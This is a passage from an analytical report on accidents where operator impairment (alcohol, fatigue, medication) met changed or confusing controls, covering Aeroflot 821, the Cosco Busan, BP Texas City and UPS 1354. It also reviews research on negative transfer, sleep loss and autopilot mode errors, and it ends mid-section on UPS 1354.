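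At 23:08:55 UTC the co-pilot asked the captain to take over. The captain protested that he couldn't do it either, then turned the wheel sharply left, which increased the left bank from 30 to 76 degrees. The co-pilot shouted "In the opposite direction!" and they seem to have partly levelled the aircraft. Nineteen seconds after his first wrong turn, the captain applied almost full left wheel again. The aircraft rolled over and hit the ground 11 seconds later.

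The investigators considered whether another display difference explained that first wrong turn. Ten of the airline's twelve 737s showed steering guidance as a pair of bars, while this aircraft and one other used a single combined symbol. When the captain took control, the symbol resembled a Tupolev indicator showing a 40-degree bank to the right. A pilot who read it that way would turn left. However, the captain had already made 20 flights with the symbol, the latest three days earlier.

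The evidence that the captain had been drinking comes from muscle tissue, because the impact left no usable blood or urine. Tissue can produce alcohol after death, so the laboratory compared his samples with those of passengers who had not drunk before the flight. His contained more alcohol, equivalent to an additional blood concentration of about 0.05% in one set of samples and 0.11% in another. The co-pilot's and flight attendants' samples did not exceed the passengers' average. Before departure, a passenger texted a friend that the captain sounded "like he is totally drunk", although an airport doctor had passed him fit to fly about an hour and a half before take-off. He had very likely drunk alcohol, but the amount is uncertain.

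His schedule was also tiring. On 11 and 12 September he had just under six hours between shifts, although the rules required 12. He then had 15 hours at home before the last flight, so the case for fatigue depends on how fully he recovered. The crash happened at 03:10 Moscow time, near the start of the part of the night when the body is least alert.

The committee gave spatial disorientation as the immediate cause. It listed weak handling skills, poor teamwork and a lack of practice in recovering with a Western attitude indicator as contributing factors, and blamed the airline's management for the wider failure. The conclusion mentions the alcohol and the work schedule but doesn't list them as contributing factors. The findings, however, connect them to the display through the captain's stress. Analysts measured the pitch of his voice and found his stress 40–70% above its normal working level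 throughout the last half hour. The committee thought alcohol and fatigue were the most likely reasons, and held that mounting stress made him return to his habits from flying Tupolevs. Psychologists who knew nothing about the crash had judged from his records that under stress he could apply only simple, highly automatic skills.

This account describes specifically how impairment and an interface change could have made each other worse. The voice recordings aren't enough to test it, though, because a captain losing control of an approach would be under stress even when sober. The co-pilot, who had also flown the Tupolev, had far fewer hours on the 737 and showed no sign of alcohol, recognised that the captain was turning the wrong way. The comparison is rough because the co-pilot had been watching the roll develop, whereas the captain had to take over in the middle of it. The co-pilot had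 also just lost control himself.

The Moscow Times' *Drunken Pilot Blamed in 2008 Perm Air Disaster* reports that criminal investigators at Russia's Investigative Committee blamed the captain's drinking and did not repeat the earlier finding about poor training. The Navy and the NTSB disagreed in a similar way over the McCain.

### The Cosco Busan

On the morning of 7 November 2007, the container ship Cosco Busan left Oakland in thick fog and struck the base of a tower of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. About 53,500 gallons of fuel oil spilled into the bay and killed more than 2,500 birds. A harbour pilot, a local expert who boards ships to guide them through confined waters, was directing the ship. He had 26 years' experience in San Francisco.

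At 08:22, about eight minutes before impact, the pilot asked the ship's master about some red triangles on the electronic chart. The master replied, "This is on bridge." The triangles marked two buoys on either side of the bridge's Delta tower. The pilot thought they marked the middle of the gap he meant to pass through, between that tower and the next one, and he steered for them. At 08:28 he pointed to the chart and asked whether this was the centre of the bridge, and the master said yes. In an argument after the collision, captured by the voice recorder, the pilot said he had thought the tower was the centre. The master later testified that he had been guessing and had not realised the question was serious.

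In *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan with the Delta Tower* (2009), the NTSB concluded that the bridge navigation systems neither caused nor contributed to the allision (a collision with a fixed object). An engineer found that the ship's radar and chart systems worked properly. The pilot told investigators that he saw about ten different electronic chart systems a week and had never come across a red triangle on any of them, but the investigators identified the triangles as the standard symbols for the buoys they marked.

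Those tests established that the equipment worked, but not that its symbols were easy to understand. The NTSB staff presentation *Influences on Master and Pilot* included the equipment's design among the possible explanations, but noted that the pilot had worked with every kind of bridge equipment he was likely to meet.

Other errors that morning had little to do with the chart. The pilot had kept a tug behind the ship as a precaution and knew that it had another job at 08:30, but he forgot to release it. He told investigators that the radar picture had become distorted and that the radar beacon marking the middle of the gap never appeared, but the ship's recorded radar images show the beacon's signal. When the vessel traffic service, which monitors shipping in the bay, radioed that he seemed to be on a heading of 235 degrees, he replied that he was steering 280. The ship was pointing at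 262 degrees. The traffic service operator had read out the direction in which the ship was moving and called it the heading, but the pilot did not follow up the discrepancy.

The NTSB attributed this pattern to medicines, and named the pilot's "degraded cognitive performance from his use of impairing prescription medications" as part of the probable cause, along with the lack of a thorough discussion between master and pilot before departure. According to Professional Mariner's *Cosco Busan investigators point to problems with Coast Guard medical evaluations*, doctors had prescribed him as many as 11 medicines in the previous year, for conditions that included depression, back pain and sleep apnoea. The NTSB inferred from his prescription history that he was "most likely" taking several of them at the time. The evidence that he was impaired is therefore this inference and a run of mistakes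 unusual for someone of his experience.

The evidence of unfamiliarity with the equipment is stronger for the ship's officers than for the pilot. All but one of the deck officers were new to the company that managed the ship, and the crew had not worked together before. The chief officer said he had never sailed with an electronic chart. The Nautical Institute's *Cosco Busan* points out that the master could have used the chart's query function to bring up the details of the buoys. Because he did not, it infers that he had either too little training or too little time to get used to the system. A master who knew the chart well might have corrected the pilot's mistake in a few seconds. If impairment and unfamiliarity combined on the Cosco Busan, the impairment was probably in one person and the unfamiliarity in another.

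### The BP Texas City refinery

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers were restarting a unit after maintenance and pumped liquid hydrocarbons into a tower about 170 feet tall for more than three hours while its outlet valve was closed. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the liquid had reached about 158 feet while the control-room instrument showed it below 10 feet and falling. That instrument measured only the bottom of the tower and was wrongly calibrated. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed through the relief system and erupted from a vent stack, forming a vapour cloud that exploded.

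The investigators found that both the day and night shifts worked long schedules. The operator at the control board that day had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and said he usually slept five to six hours a night. Van Dongen's volunteers were still getting worse after two weeks of similar nights, and this operator had been working for twice as long. The agency concluded that he was likely fatigued. It also described the crew concentrating on spikes in the tower's pressure without asking what was causing them. Tired people typically narrow their attention this way, but so do distracted or overloaded people, and this operator was running three process units at once.

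The control display showed the flow of liquid into the tower on one screen and the flow out on another, and neither screen showed the difference. To tell whether the tower was filling up, an operator had to check both screens, remember the figures and subtract one from the other. Lapses of attention interrupt this sort of task, so short sleep plausibly made the divided display more dangerous.

Texas City, however, doesn't fit this report's definition of interface change well. The operators were using their usual display, which was poorly designed, but the plant was in a different state. In steady running, roughly as much liquid leaves a tower as enters it, so operators can usually manage without a running balance of flow in and out, but they need one during a start-up. The faulty level reading would also have misled a rested operator, who might still have noticed that liquid was going in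 and none was coming out.

The Chemical Safety Board blamed organisational and safety failings at every level of BP rather than naming a single probable cause. It counted fatigue and the display among the conditions that made the operators' errors more likely, along with outdated procedures, weak training, poor communication between shifts, and the lack of an experienced supervisor during the start-up.

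### How well each half is documented

The grades below are judgements of how strongly the evidence shows that each condition was present, not that it caused the accident.

| Accident | Operator impairment | Unfamiliar controls or displays | Official view of the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation CJ4, 2016 | Moderate: nearly 17 hours awake, but adequate sleep beforehand and no toxicology | Strong for the autopilot button and missing light; weak for the attitude indicator | NTSB listed both as contributing factors |
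| Aeroflot 821, 2008 | Strong for alcohol, though the amount is uncertain; moderate for fatigue | Strong: opposite attitude indicator and unequal throttles | Safety investigators linked the two; criminal investigators blamed alcohol |
| Cosco Busan, 2007 | Moderate: inferred from prescriptions and unusual errors | Weak for the pilot; moderate for the ship's officers | NTSB blamed medication and excluded the navigation systems |
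| Texas City, 2005 | Moderate to strong: 29 consecutive 12-hour shifts and self-reported short sleep | Strong evidence of a poor display; weak evidence of a changed one | Chemical Safety Board treated both as conditions that made errors more likely |

Only Aeroflot 821 has strong evidence of both impairment and unfamiliar controls. Even there, the captain might have turned the wrong way without alcohol, since the Denver instructors had seen other Russian pilots struggle with the same instrument. In the CJ4 case, the NTSB endorsed the pairing most explicitly, but on thinner evidence, because it had to infer from the flight path that the autopilot was off.

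We also cannot tell from these four accidents how often the pairing does harm, because we chose accidents in which investigators reported both an impaired operator and a problem with the controls or displays. Adding UPS flight 1354 and Helios flight 522, two air crashes whose crews misunderstood the state of their automation, would not help. Suppose that one flight in fifty has a tired pilot in an unfamiliar cockpit. If one crash in fifty also involves this pairing, it may add no risk, but if ten in fifty do, it deserves serious attention.

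It is hard to find out how many uneventful flights, watches and shifts combined an impaired operator with unfamiliar controls. Investigators reconstructed the CJ4 pilot's sleep from his phone because he had crashed. If he had noticed the missing indication, engaged the autopilot and landed at Columbus, nobody would have recorded that he had been awake for 17 hours and had pressed the wrong button.

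## Why do changed controls mislead skilled operators, and what does fatigue add?

The Citation pilot who pressed the wrong autopilot buttons in training had more than 370 hours in a jet with a different panel. That experience made him a better pilot, but it probably also taught him to reach for controls where the other panel had them. Rested people make the same kind of error, called negative transfer, when they borrow a car and turn on the wipers instead of the indicator. They notice almost at once, and fatigue may matter most by making such errors harder to notice.

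### How a practised action goes wrong

Raissi, Dimara and colleagues (2020), in *Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces*, describe three phases in learning an interface. A beginner works out what to do, then learns how to do it, and after enough practice makes the movement almost automatically, with little thought. The time each action takes falls along a curve known as the power law of practice:

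T = a × P^b + c

T is the time for one action and P is the number of times the person has practised it. The constant a is how much there is to learn, b (a negative number) is how quickly the person learns, and c is the shortest time even an expert can reach. Suppose a is 2 seconds, b is −0.5 and c is half a second. The first press of a button then takes 2.5 seconds, the hundredth 0.7 and the ten-thousandth 0.52. The last 9,900 presses cut the time by less than a fifth of a second, but each one repeats the link between the alarm and that spot on the panel.

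The control-room operator, who has answered alarms for six years, is at the flat end of this curve. Her hand starts moving before she has read anything. On the old panel this was useful because it left her attention free for whatever had set off the alarm. After the weekend's changes, the alarm sounds the same, the panel looks much the same, and there is still a button at the lower left. These cues trigger the same movement, and she presses the button, which now stops the pump. Calling this a bad decision is a little misleading, because her response was largely automatic.

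Everyday software produces a mild version of the same effect. People who answer the same phone dialog repeatedly become faster and more accurate, but they lose all of that gain when something disrupts the habit. *The cognitive costs of upgrades* (2018) attributes many users' dislike of new versions of programs to negative transfer and the loss of a mental map of where things are. Some users put off upgrading, which can expose them to security risks.

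### Why a small change can be worse than a new machine

A changed machine misleads skilled operators when it looks like the old one but works differently. An operator facing a completely unfamiliar machine has no practiced movement to make, so she stops and reads the labels.

Besnard and Cacitti (2005), in *Interface changes causing accidents*, began with a fatal error by a steelworks operator. They suspected that a change in the controls had led to it, and they reproduced the suspected cause in an experiment. They expected errors to be more likely when nothing about the changed interface inhibited the old way of working, and the results supported this. In their explanation, experts save mental effort by storing schemas, which are ready-made patterns of action for familiar kinds of situation, and applying the nearest one that fits well enough. An expert who mistakes a new device for a familiar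 one will therefore try the old procedure on it.

The experiment makes the steelworks explanation plausible, but it can't establish what the operator was thinking, and the cause of the death is still only suspected. The result suggests that changed controls mislead people when the old action is still possible. A cover over the lower-left button would have forced the operator to stop and look.

Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, found the same idea in scattered research on aviation, office work, language learning and business. Researchers in these fields distinguish surface similarity (the two tasks look alike) from structural similarity (the rules, goals and controls work alike). Skills usually carry over well when both are high. The danger arises when two tasks look alike but work differently. Pennings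 and colleagues also cite a 1985 finding that transfer between two very similar tasks is mostly positive, but causes harm when the few differences affect crucial elements. An operator may therefore do better overall on a slightly altered panel than on a completely new one, but still make an error with a crucial control, such as the pump's.

Some of the people Raissi and colleagues interviewed had experienced this. One used a French AZERTY keyboard at home and an English QWERTY keyboard at work. He compared moving between them to switching modes, and said he made one error on each change "but not two". He also had two phone keyboards that were nearly identical except for the position of the full stop. He made far more errors with those and never felt that he had switched. Two or three recollections are weak evidence, but they fit the theory.

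### Moving four symbols on a grid

The experiment that followed these interviews is more ambiguous. Raissi and colleagues gave 54 people a tablet showing a grid of 18 symbols and asked them to tap sequences of four as fast as they could. Only eight of the symbols were ever targets. Everyone practised one layout for about ten minutes, or roughly 70 taps per target, and their performance levelled off. A third then took a break while the others practised a layout with either four or eight symbols moved. Everyone then returned to the original layout, and the whole cycle was repeated once.

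| Change in time per tap, compared with the end of the last practice on the old layout | Break instead of a new layout | Four symbols moved | Eight symbols moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First switch to the changed layout | – | +86 ms | +170 ms |
| First return to the old layout | −37 ms | +52 ms | +95 ms |

By the end of practice a tap took around 0.9 seconds, so these delays are small. But they appeared on the old layout, which people had already mastered, after only ten minutes with a slightly different grid. For operators who switch between two consoles or two variants of an aircraft, the familiar equipment therefore isn't entirely safe either. The delay shrank with repetition. Averaged over all three groups, including the one that only took breaks, people were no slower on their second return to the old layout than at the end of their previous practice on it.

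In Raissi and colleagues' study, the slowdown was clearly larger for symbols that had moved than for those that had not. For the unmoved symbols alone, the difference between the three groups was not statistically significant, so the figures don't quite support their conclusion that even small changes slowed people down on the whole of the old layout.

The experiment also doesn't show that small changes are worse than large ones. On the first switch, moving eight symbols slowed people about twice as much as moving four, as expected for average speed. The grid had nothing like the pump, where a single wrong press does serious damage, and no group learned a completely new layout. The changes had no measurable effect on errors. But the tablet beeped at each wrong tap and made the person tap again, and people may have slowed down to be careful because they had nothing else to concentrate on.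 Raissi and colleagues expect that someone with a larger job in mind, such as writing an email, would make errors instead. That's a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

### What instructors have seen

Good experiments on negative transfer among professionals are rare. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies of any kind, most of them in laboratory settings unlike an airline pilot's work, so they interviewed ten training experts: eight from aviation, one from medicine and one from shipping.

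One expert said that pilots train to abort within about a second if an engine fails early in the take-off run, and that instructors drill this until it is automatic. He claimed, without giving a source, that 90% of pilots also abort when a tyre bursts, which is the wrong response because the damaged wheels can no longer stop the aircraft before the end of the runway. In another story, a pilot uses a simulator trick to rescue a late landing by touching down with the power on. In the real aircraft, if the wheels bounce with the power above a certain limit, the spoilers (panels that help to keep the aircraft on the ground) retract and it begins to fly again.

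The background to the study is a fatal crash in November 2001. An American Airlines Airbus ran into turbulent air behind another aircraft just after leaving New York, and the pilot's heavy rudder inputs in both directions tore off the rudder. The NTSB thought an unrealistic simulator exercise might have taught him to react aggressively. His controls had not changed, but an action he had learned in the simulator had a different effect in the real aircraft.

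Several of the ten experts interviewed said that people fall back on old habits under stress, especially when something unexpected happens, and that pilots moving to another aircraft type need extra training to unlearn what worked on the last one. Some of them also recommended drilling basic skills until they become "muscle memory", so that pilots can still act under stress. These recommendations can both be right, because drilling protects a pilot while the controls stay the same but makes the wrong action more likely when they change. The experts' reports are best treated as hypotheses to test, since the researchers drew the experts from their own network and did not record the interviews, and all ten agreed that their organisations rarely measure the effects of training.

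### Catching the mistake

To recover from pressing the wrong button, the operator has to notice that something unexpected has happened, connect it with what she just did, give up her belief about what the button does, and find the right one. If she fails at any step, the pump stays stopped. Noticing was not enough for the McCain's helmsman, who saw immediately that the ship was not responding to his wheel but concluded that the steering had broken.

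In *Feedback Blunting*, Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2015) studied a simplified version of this task. They kept 26 healthy adults in a laboratory for six days and nights and randomly assigned 13 of them to stay awake for 62 hours. They tested everyone at the start, after the sleep-deprived group's two nights awake, and again after two nights of recovery. Participants saw numbers one at a time and had less than a second to respond or hold back. Some numbers were "go" and the rest "no go", and participants could learn which only from the outcomes. A correct response to a "go" number earned pretend money, and an error lost it. Partway through, the experimenters swapped the two sets without warning.

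Ferguson reports in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, the university's account of the experiment, that rested people caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleep-deprived group had almost no success even after 40. The sleep-deprived group's skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal based on sweating, also responded less to the feedback. Whitney and the other researchers call this feedback blunting. The person may notice the error but feel it less strongly, or fail to connect it to the choice that caused it.

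The tired participants had more lapses of attention, which could have made them miss feedback, but the researchers found that these lapses could not account for the trouble with the reversal. Fatigue did not significantly affect how fast they searched short-term memory either. Later work also suggests that lapses do not explain the difficulty, because hiding part of the information from rested people to imitate lapses did not reproduce the pattern seen after sleep loss.

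Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to a control room. The sleep-deprived group had been awake for 62 hours, far longer than a night shift or even the McCain lee helmsman's sleepless night, though the same kind of impairment has since been found after 30.5 hours. A larger difficulty is that the rule people had to abandon was a few minutes old. Our operator's belief about the lower-left button is six years old, which might make it much harder to give up, although she can read the label. The results are also hard to interpret because the sleep-deprived group had learned the original rule less well, and a score near zero could mean either that they were still following it or that they had stopped telling the numbers apart.

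Evidence from milder sleep loss is mixed on the mechanism. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people used negative feedback less well as early as eight hours into the deprivation period, before the consistent drop in alertness at 15 to 20 hours. It also suggests that poor attention may be part of the reason, which is at odds with *Feedback Blunting*. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* describes a "reward-chasing" pattern in people on repeated short nights, who still responded to gains but seemed to put less effort into combining feedback over time. If that holds up, a tired operator could keep noticing when things work but be slower to see that they have stopped working.

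### Routine survives better than revision

Sleep-deprived people can still do well on some demanding tasks. Harrison and Horne (2000), in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, reviewed studies in which volunteers' scores on intelligence tests, critical reasoning and well-practised logical tasks held up for 36 hours or more without sleep. The usual explanation was that people compensate by trying harder when a problem is difficult and interesting, but their attention drifts when it is dull.

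Harrison and Horne accept this for tasks with fixed rules, but argue that it fails when the situation changes and people have to drop a plan. In one of their experiments, volunteers ran a simulated business in a market that grew steadily more crowded. After 36 hours awake, they kept making the decisions that had worked earlier and ended up insolvent or close to it, while the rested players did well. The same sleepless players scored normally on a long test of critical reasoning. They could take in the information but apparently could not use it to change their plan.

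Other studies in the review show similar persistence. Partially sleep-deprived volunteers stuck to a sorting rule on a card test after it was clearly no longer appropriate. In an exercise lasting up to 80 hours, soldiers began at around 36 hours to let their maps go out of date and put off jobs they had previously done at once. This looks like compensatory control, in which people protect the main task by putting more effort into it and neglecting lesser ones. A tired operator might likewise neglect to check that a button did what it should.

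The study closest to the problem of a changed control used a word task rather than a machine. Harrison and Horne read people sentences with an obvious last word missing, such as one about carving a turkey with a sharp something, and asked them to supply a word that did not fit. For the turkey sentence, they had to hold back "knife". After 36 hours awake, participants took longer and more often gave the obvious word or one related to it. They had practiced the obvious response all their lives, unlike the numbers in the reversal task.

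Boredom is an older explanation for results like these. In a 1964 study of naval personnel playing two simulated battle games, 30 hours without sleep badly impaired performance in the game that required planning but not in the one that required tracking and interception, and the experimenter thought the players had lost interest in the planning game. Harrison and Horne reply that they kept their tasks short and stimulating, and that a loss of motivation should have impaired performance on the reasoning tests as well. I don't find the boredom explanation very convincing for the sentence task. But much of the evidence for the claim comes from their laboratory, and Spaeth and colleagues list several tests of inhibition on which short sleep did not measurably impair performance.

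Whitney, Kurinec and Hinson (2023), in *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, offer a reason for the uneven pattern. They compare sleep loss to a mild, temporary form of the amnesia that follows damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure that ties separate pieces of information together. Sleep-deprived people keep some practised skills and can still recognise single items, but they are worse at remembering which items went together. In one experiment, sleep-deprived people who correctly recognised a word they had heard were less able to say whether a man or a woman had spoken it.

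In a control room, a sleep-deprived operator might retain the old movement but fail to connect the new layout with the panel in front of her, even if she remembers both layouts perfectly well. This application is an inference, and Whitney, Kurinec and Hinson warn that the evidence on unconscious skills after sleep loss is limited.

### Does fatigue push people back into habit?

Whether fatigue also strengthens habits, or at least shifts control to them, is less certain. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Chen, Liang and colleagues (2017), *Sleep Deprivation Promotes Habitual Control over Goal-Directed Control*, and its result depends on when people lost sleep.

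Participants saw a box with a picture of a fruit on it and pressed left or right to open it. A correct press revealed another fruit inside and earned points. The experimenters then told participants that certain fruits inside the boxes were now worthless and that they should stop opening the boxes that held them. If people pressed anyway, Chen and colleagues counted it as a "slip of action" and took it as a sign of habit. People who went without sleep before both the training and the test made more slips than rested people, but those who lost sleep only before the test did not.

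Boddez, Buabang and colleagues (2018), in a commentary on the experiment, argue that habit is not needed to explain either result. During training, people could earn every point by learning which way to press for each box, without noticing what was inside. If sleep loss made them worse at memorising the contents, they would later fail to recognise which boxes held the worthless fruit, and would press while still trying to earn points. In line with this, people who trained without sleep knew less about which box held which fruit, while those who trained rested did not differ from the controls.

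The second experiment is more relevant to operators, who usually learn their old controls over months or years, on many rested days, and then meet the new ones tired. Chen and colleagues found no effect in that arrangement. The first experiment is closer to a different hazard, in which a crew gets its briefing on the new console at the end of a night shift and never properly takes it in. If Boddez and colleagues are right, an operator in that crew doesn't know the new layout, and she still won't know it after a good night's sleep.

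The test is also open to doubt. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, point out that researchers can't tell from slips on this kind of task whether a person's habits are unusually strong or their deliberate control is weak. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to create habits in people experimentally, although overtraining reliably creates them in rats. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that if an experiment doesn't make the outcome worthless to participants, researchers will mistake ordinary goal-seeking for habit.

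The evidence on stress is similar. *Understanding Lifestyle Dissonance*, a 2026 review of health behaviour, reports that stress does not push everyone towards habit, and that the shift is strongest in people who release more of the stress hormone cortisol. The instructors' stories of pilots reverting under pressure and the Perm investigators' theory about the captain are consistent with this, but they are not measurements.

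So the claim that sleep-deprived people revert to habit is weaker than it sounds. There is better evidence that they are slow to revise a choice that has stopped working, and that evidence does not depend on how habit is defined.

### The slip and the missed correction

Putting these pieces together gives a simple hypothesis: the new interface causes the slip, and the impairment stops the operator from catching it.

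Invented numbers can illustrate a consequence of the hypothesis. Suppose an operator presses a wrong control once in 1,000 actions on a familiar panel and 10 times in 1,000 on a changed one, and that a rested operator fails to catch one slip in ten, while a tired one fails to catch three in ten. The uncaught slips per 10,000 actions are then as follows.

| | Familiar panel | Changed panel |
|---|---|---|
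| Rested operator | 1 | 10 |
| Tired operator | 3 | 30 |

Tiredness alone adds 2 uncaught slips to a baseline of 1, and the changed panel alone adds 9, so simple addition predicts 12 for the two together. The table gives 30. The excess arises only because harm requires both a slip and a missed correction, so the two rates multiply. The example does not assume that tired people slip more often or that the changed panel is harder to read. If we expect the risks to multiply, the table shows no interaction, because tiredness triples the baseline and the changed panel raises it tenfold, which together give 30.

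Real cases won't divide so neatly, because fatigue probably causes some slips by itself. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, a 2026 study, tested 40 people after 40 hours awake and found that they made more errors, including failures to hold back a response. After three hours in bed, their reaction times had returned to normal, but their ability to hold back a response had not. Eight hours in bed restored both. A supervisor who checked those people with a simple reaction test after a short nap might have sent them to a changed panel while they were still especially likely to press the old button. The interface can also hide a slip, as the McCain's small green text did, and a rested crew would have had trouble with that too.

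The evidence for the two parts of the hypothesis comes from separate experiments. Rested people get slower on a changed layout and make more errors when a changed interface still allows the old action. Volunteers who have gone without sleep struggle to abandon a rule or plan that has stopped working. None of these experiments gave a changed panel to experienced operators who were short of sleep, so none tested the step from a slip to a missed correction. The only impairment they tested was sleep loss, not alcohol, medicines or lack of oxygen. The captain at Perm acted as the hypothesis predicts when he turned the wheel left a second time, after his co-pilot had shouted that it was the wrong way. But he had probably been drinking, so the studies of feedback and sleep can't be applied to his case.

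A direct test would have to record both how often operators start the wrong action and how long they persist with it. If the hypothesis is right, tired and rested operators should press the old button about equally often the first time, but the tired ones should be much more likely to press it again.

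## Why do operators lose track of which mode the automation is in?

After the weekend's changes, the control-room operator's lower-left button always stopped the pump, so she could rely on it once she had learned the new layout. A machine with modes is harder to keep track of because the same button might silence an alarm in one mode and stop a pump in another. The operator has to know what each control does in each mode and which mode is currently active.

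Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares mode errors to mistakes with a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to turn on the DVD player but turns off the television because the remote is still in television mode. The same press would have been correct in DVD mode. Some people get so tired of this that they go back to a separate remote for each device, but pilots don't have that option.

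### From text editors to airliners

The psychologist Donald Norman described mode errors in the early 1980s, in research on everyday slips. In some text editors of the time, the same key typed a letter in one mode and ran a command in another, so a person who thought they were writing a sentence could delete part of the document. Norman counted this as a slip because the person's goal was sensible but the action suited a different mode.

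*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the accident textbook *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as a breakdown of the person and the machine together. It requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode. An investigator who writes only "pilot error" or only "poor design" therefore leaves out one of the two causes.

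Unlike a text editor of that kind, which stayed in its mode until the typist changed it, an airliner's autopilot may change mode several times during a descent without anyone touching it. In a study for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) examined how pilots coped with the flight management system, the computer that stores an aircraft's route and can steer along it. The study combined pilots' own accounts with a simulator experiment on how well pilots understood the system. Most of the difficulties in the experiment came from losing track of the mode or from gaps in the pilots' understanding of the system, and they appeared mainly in unusual situations when time was short.

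Two years later, Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* that flexible machines demand more of their operators. Each extra mode gives the operator another way to do the job, but also more to know about the system, another choice to make, and another possibility to consider when working out what the machine is doing. Designers who add modes without helping operators with this extra work create new kinds of error.

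Mode awareness is the ability to track and anticipate an automated system's behaviour. When it fails, what the aircraft does surprises the crew, and pilots describing such incidents ask questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" In 1996 a study team set up by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that crews were vulnerable to losing mode awareness. In 2013 a joint FAA and industry working group credited automation with large improvements in safety but still listed mode confusion among the remaining problems.

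Asaf Degani asked why people change modes at all. In *Modes in human-automation interaction*, Degani and Kirlik (1995) used a field study of pilots, controllers and technicians to propose a framework that covers the operating environment as well as the person and the machine. The environment clearly mattered on the McCain, whose captain used backup manual mode partly because he had reason to distrust the automated functions.

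### What hides a mode change

Losing track of the mode is dangerous only when a control has different effects in different modes. The danger is greatest when one of those effects is serious and the control feels the same to the touch in each mode.

People can often remember the mode if they chose it themselves. When a machine changes mode on its own, because it has reached a set altitude or detected a fault, the operator has no action to remember. Operators can also miss a mode change that is a side effect of something else they did. On the McCain, moving control of one throttle to another seat also unlinked the two throttles.

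The operator then depends on the display. A NASA diagram reproduced in AeroSafety World (2008) shows an airliner's mode indicated by lamps on the flight control panel and short green or white text on the main flight displays. A pilot who reads the text will learn the mode, but a change from one green abbreviation to another does little to attract attention. The McCain's display had the same weakness, and the CJ4's autopilot button had no light.

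### A trap with four modes

These causes can combine in a very small machine. The following example simplifies a problem on the MD-88 airliner, in which the aircraft climbed past the altitude the crew had set.

An autopilot is taking an airliner up to 10,000 feet. The pilot sets the rate of climb by turning a wheel. The autopilot has four modes:

- **Climb, armed.** It climbs at the chosen rate and will level off at 10,000 feet.
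- **Capture.** It starts this mode by itself a few hundred feet below the target, and gradually levels the aircraft.
- **Hold.** It flies level at 10,000 feet.
- **Climb, unarmed.** It climbs at the chosen rate, with no altitude at which to stop.

```
                 nears 10,000 ft            reaches 10,000 ft
 CLIMB, ARMED  ------------------>  CAPTURE  ----------------->  HOLD

|

|  pilot turns the wheel

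v
                                CLIMB, UNARMED  (does not level off)
```

The pilot's mental model is simpler, because on most flights nobody needs anything more:

```
          reaches 10,000 ft
 CLIMB  --------------------->  HOLD

 (turning the wheel only changes the rate of climb)
```

This model is right as long as the pilot doesn't turn the wheel near the top of the climb. Suppose the pilot decides at 9,600 feet that the climb is too steep and turns the wheel to reduce it. A minute earlier, this would have changed only the climb rate. But by 9,600 feet the autopilot has entered Capture and disarmed the altitude, because levelling off has begun. Turning the wheel in this mode puts the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with no altitude armed, so the aircraft climbs more gently, as the pilot intended, but continues past 10,000 feet.

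Analysts use formal methods to find such traps. They write both models as lists of states and the changes between them, feed the same events to each, and record every resulting pair of states.

| Event | Autopilot's actual mode | Mode in the pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the climb | Climb, armed | Climb |
| Aircraft nears 10,000 feet | Capture | Climb |
| Pilot turns the wheel | Climb, unarmed | Climb |
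| Aircraft reaches 10,000 feet | Climb, unarmed | Hold |

The autopilot's four actual modes and the two modes the pilot might believe it is in make eight possible pairs, five of which can occur during this climb. The last row is the dangerous one, because the pilot expects level flight while the autopilot is still climbing. The pilot's model had stopped matching the autopilot two rows earlier, when the autopilot entered Capture, but nothing the pilot could feel or see out of the window would have shown it.

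An analyst can do this on paper for four modes. Real autopilots have far too many combinations, so analysts use a program called a model checker to work through all the sequences of events in the model and report any that lead to a mismatch. In a 2002 paper, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used this approach to find the trap in a model of the MD-88's autopilot. The same year, Degani and the engineer Michael Heymann published a related method for checking whether a display gives the operator enough information to predict what the machine will do next.

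The comparison also suggests that designers could fix the problem by keeping the altitude armed when the pilot turns the wheel during Capture. The pilot's two-state model would then be good enough. Adding the word "capture" to the display is a weaker fix, because it works only if the pilot reads it within a few seconds and remembers what the wheel does in that mode.

This kind of analysis shows whether an interface can mislead a pilot, but not how often it does, and its results depend on the analyst having guessed the pilot's mental model correctly. It also leaves out fatigue, so it predicts that rested and tired pilots with the same two-state model will be misled equally often. But a tired pilot who fully understands Capture may fail to notice that it has begun, and any tired pilot may take longer to see the altimeter go past 10,000.

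### UPS flight 1354

At 04:47 on 14 August 2013, a UPS Airbus A300 cargo jet hit trees about a mile short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The sequence of events in the NTSB's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014) starts with the closure of the airport's longest runway, the only one with a full instrument approach, from 04:00 to 05:00. The flight was due at 04:51. The other runway had a "nonprecision" approach, meaning that ground equipment helped crews line up with the runway but gave no guidance on height.

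The crew planned to have the flight management computer calculate a descent path for the autopilot to follow, which UPS called a profile approach. This works only if the flight plan in the computer contains just the points on the approach. Earlier in the flight the crew had set the computer to fly directly to the airport, and that leg was still in the plan. The captain, who was flying, should have asked the first officer to verify the plan, and she should have checked it, but neither did. The NTSB found that a conversation about unrelated company matters had distracted them.

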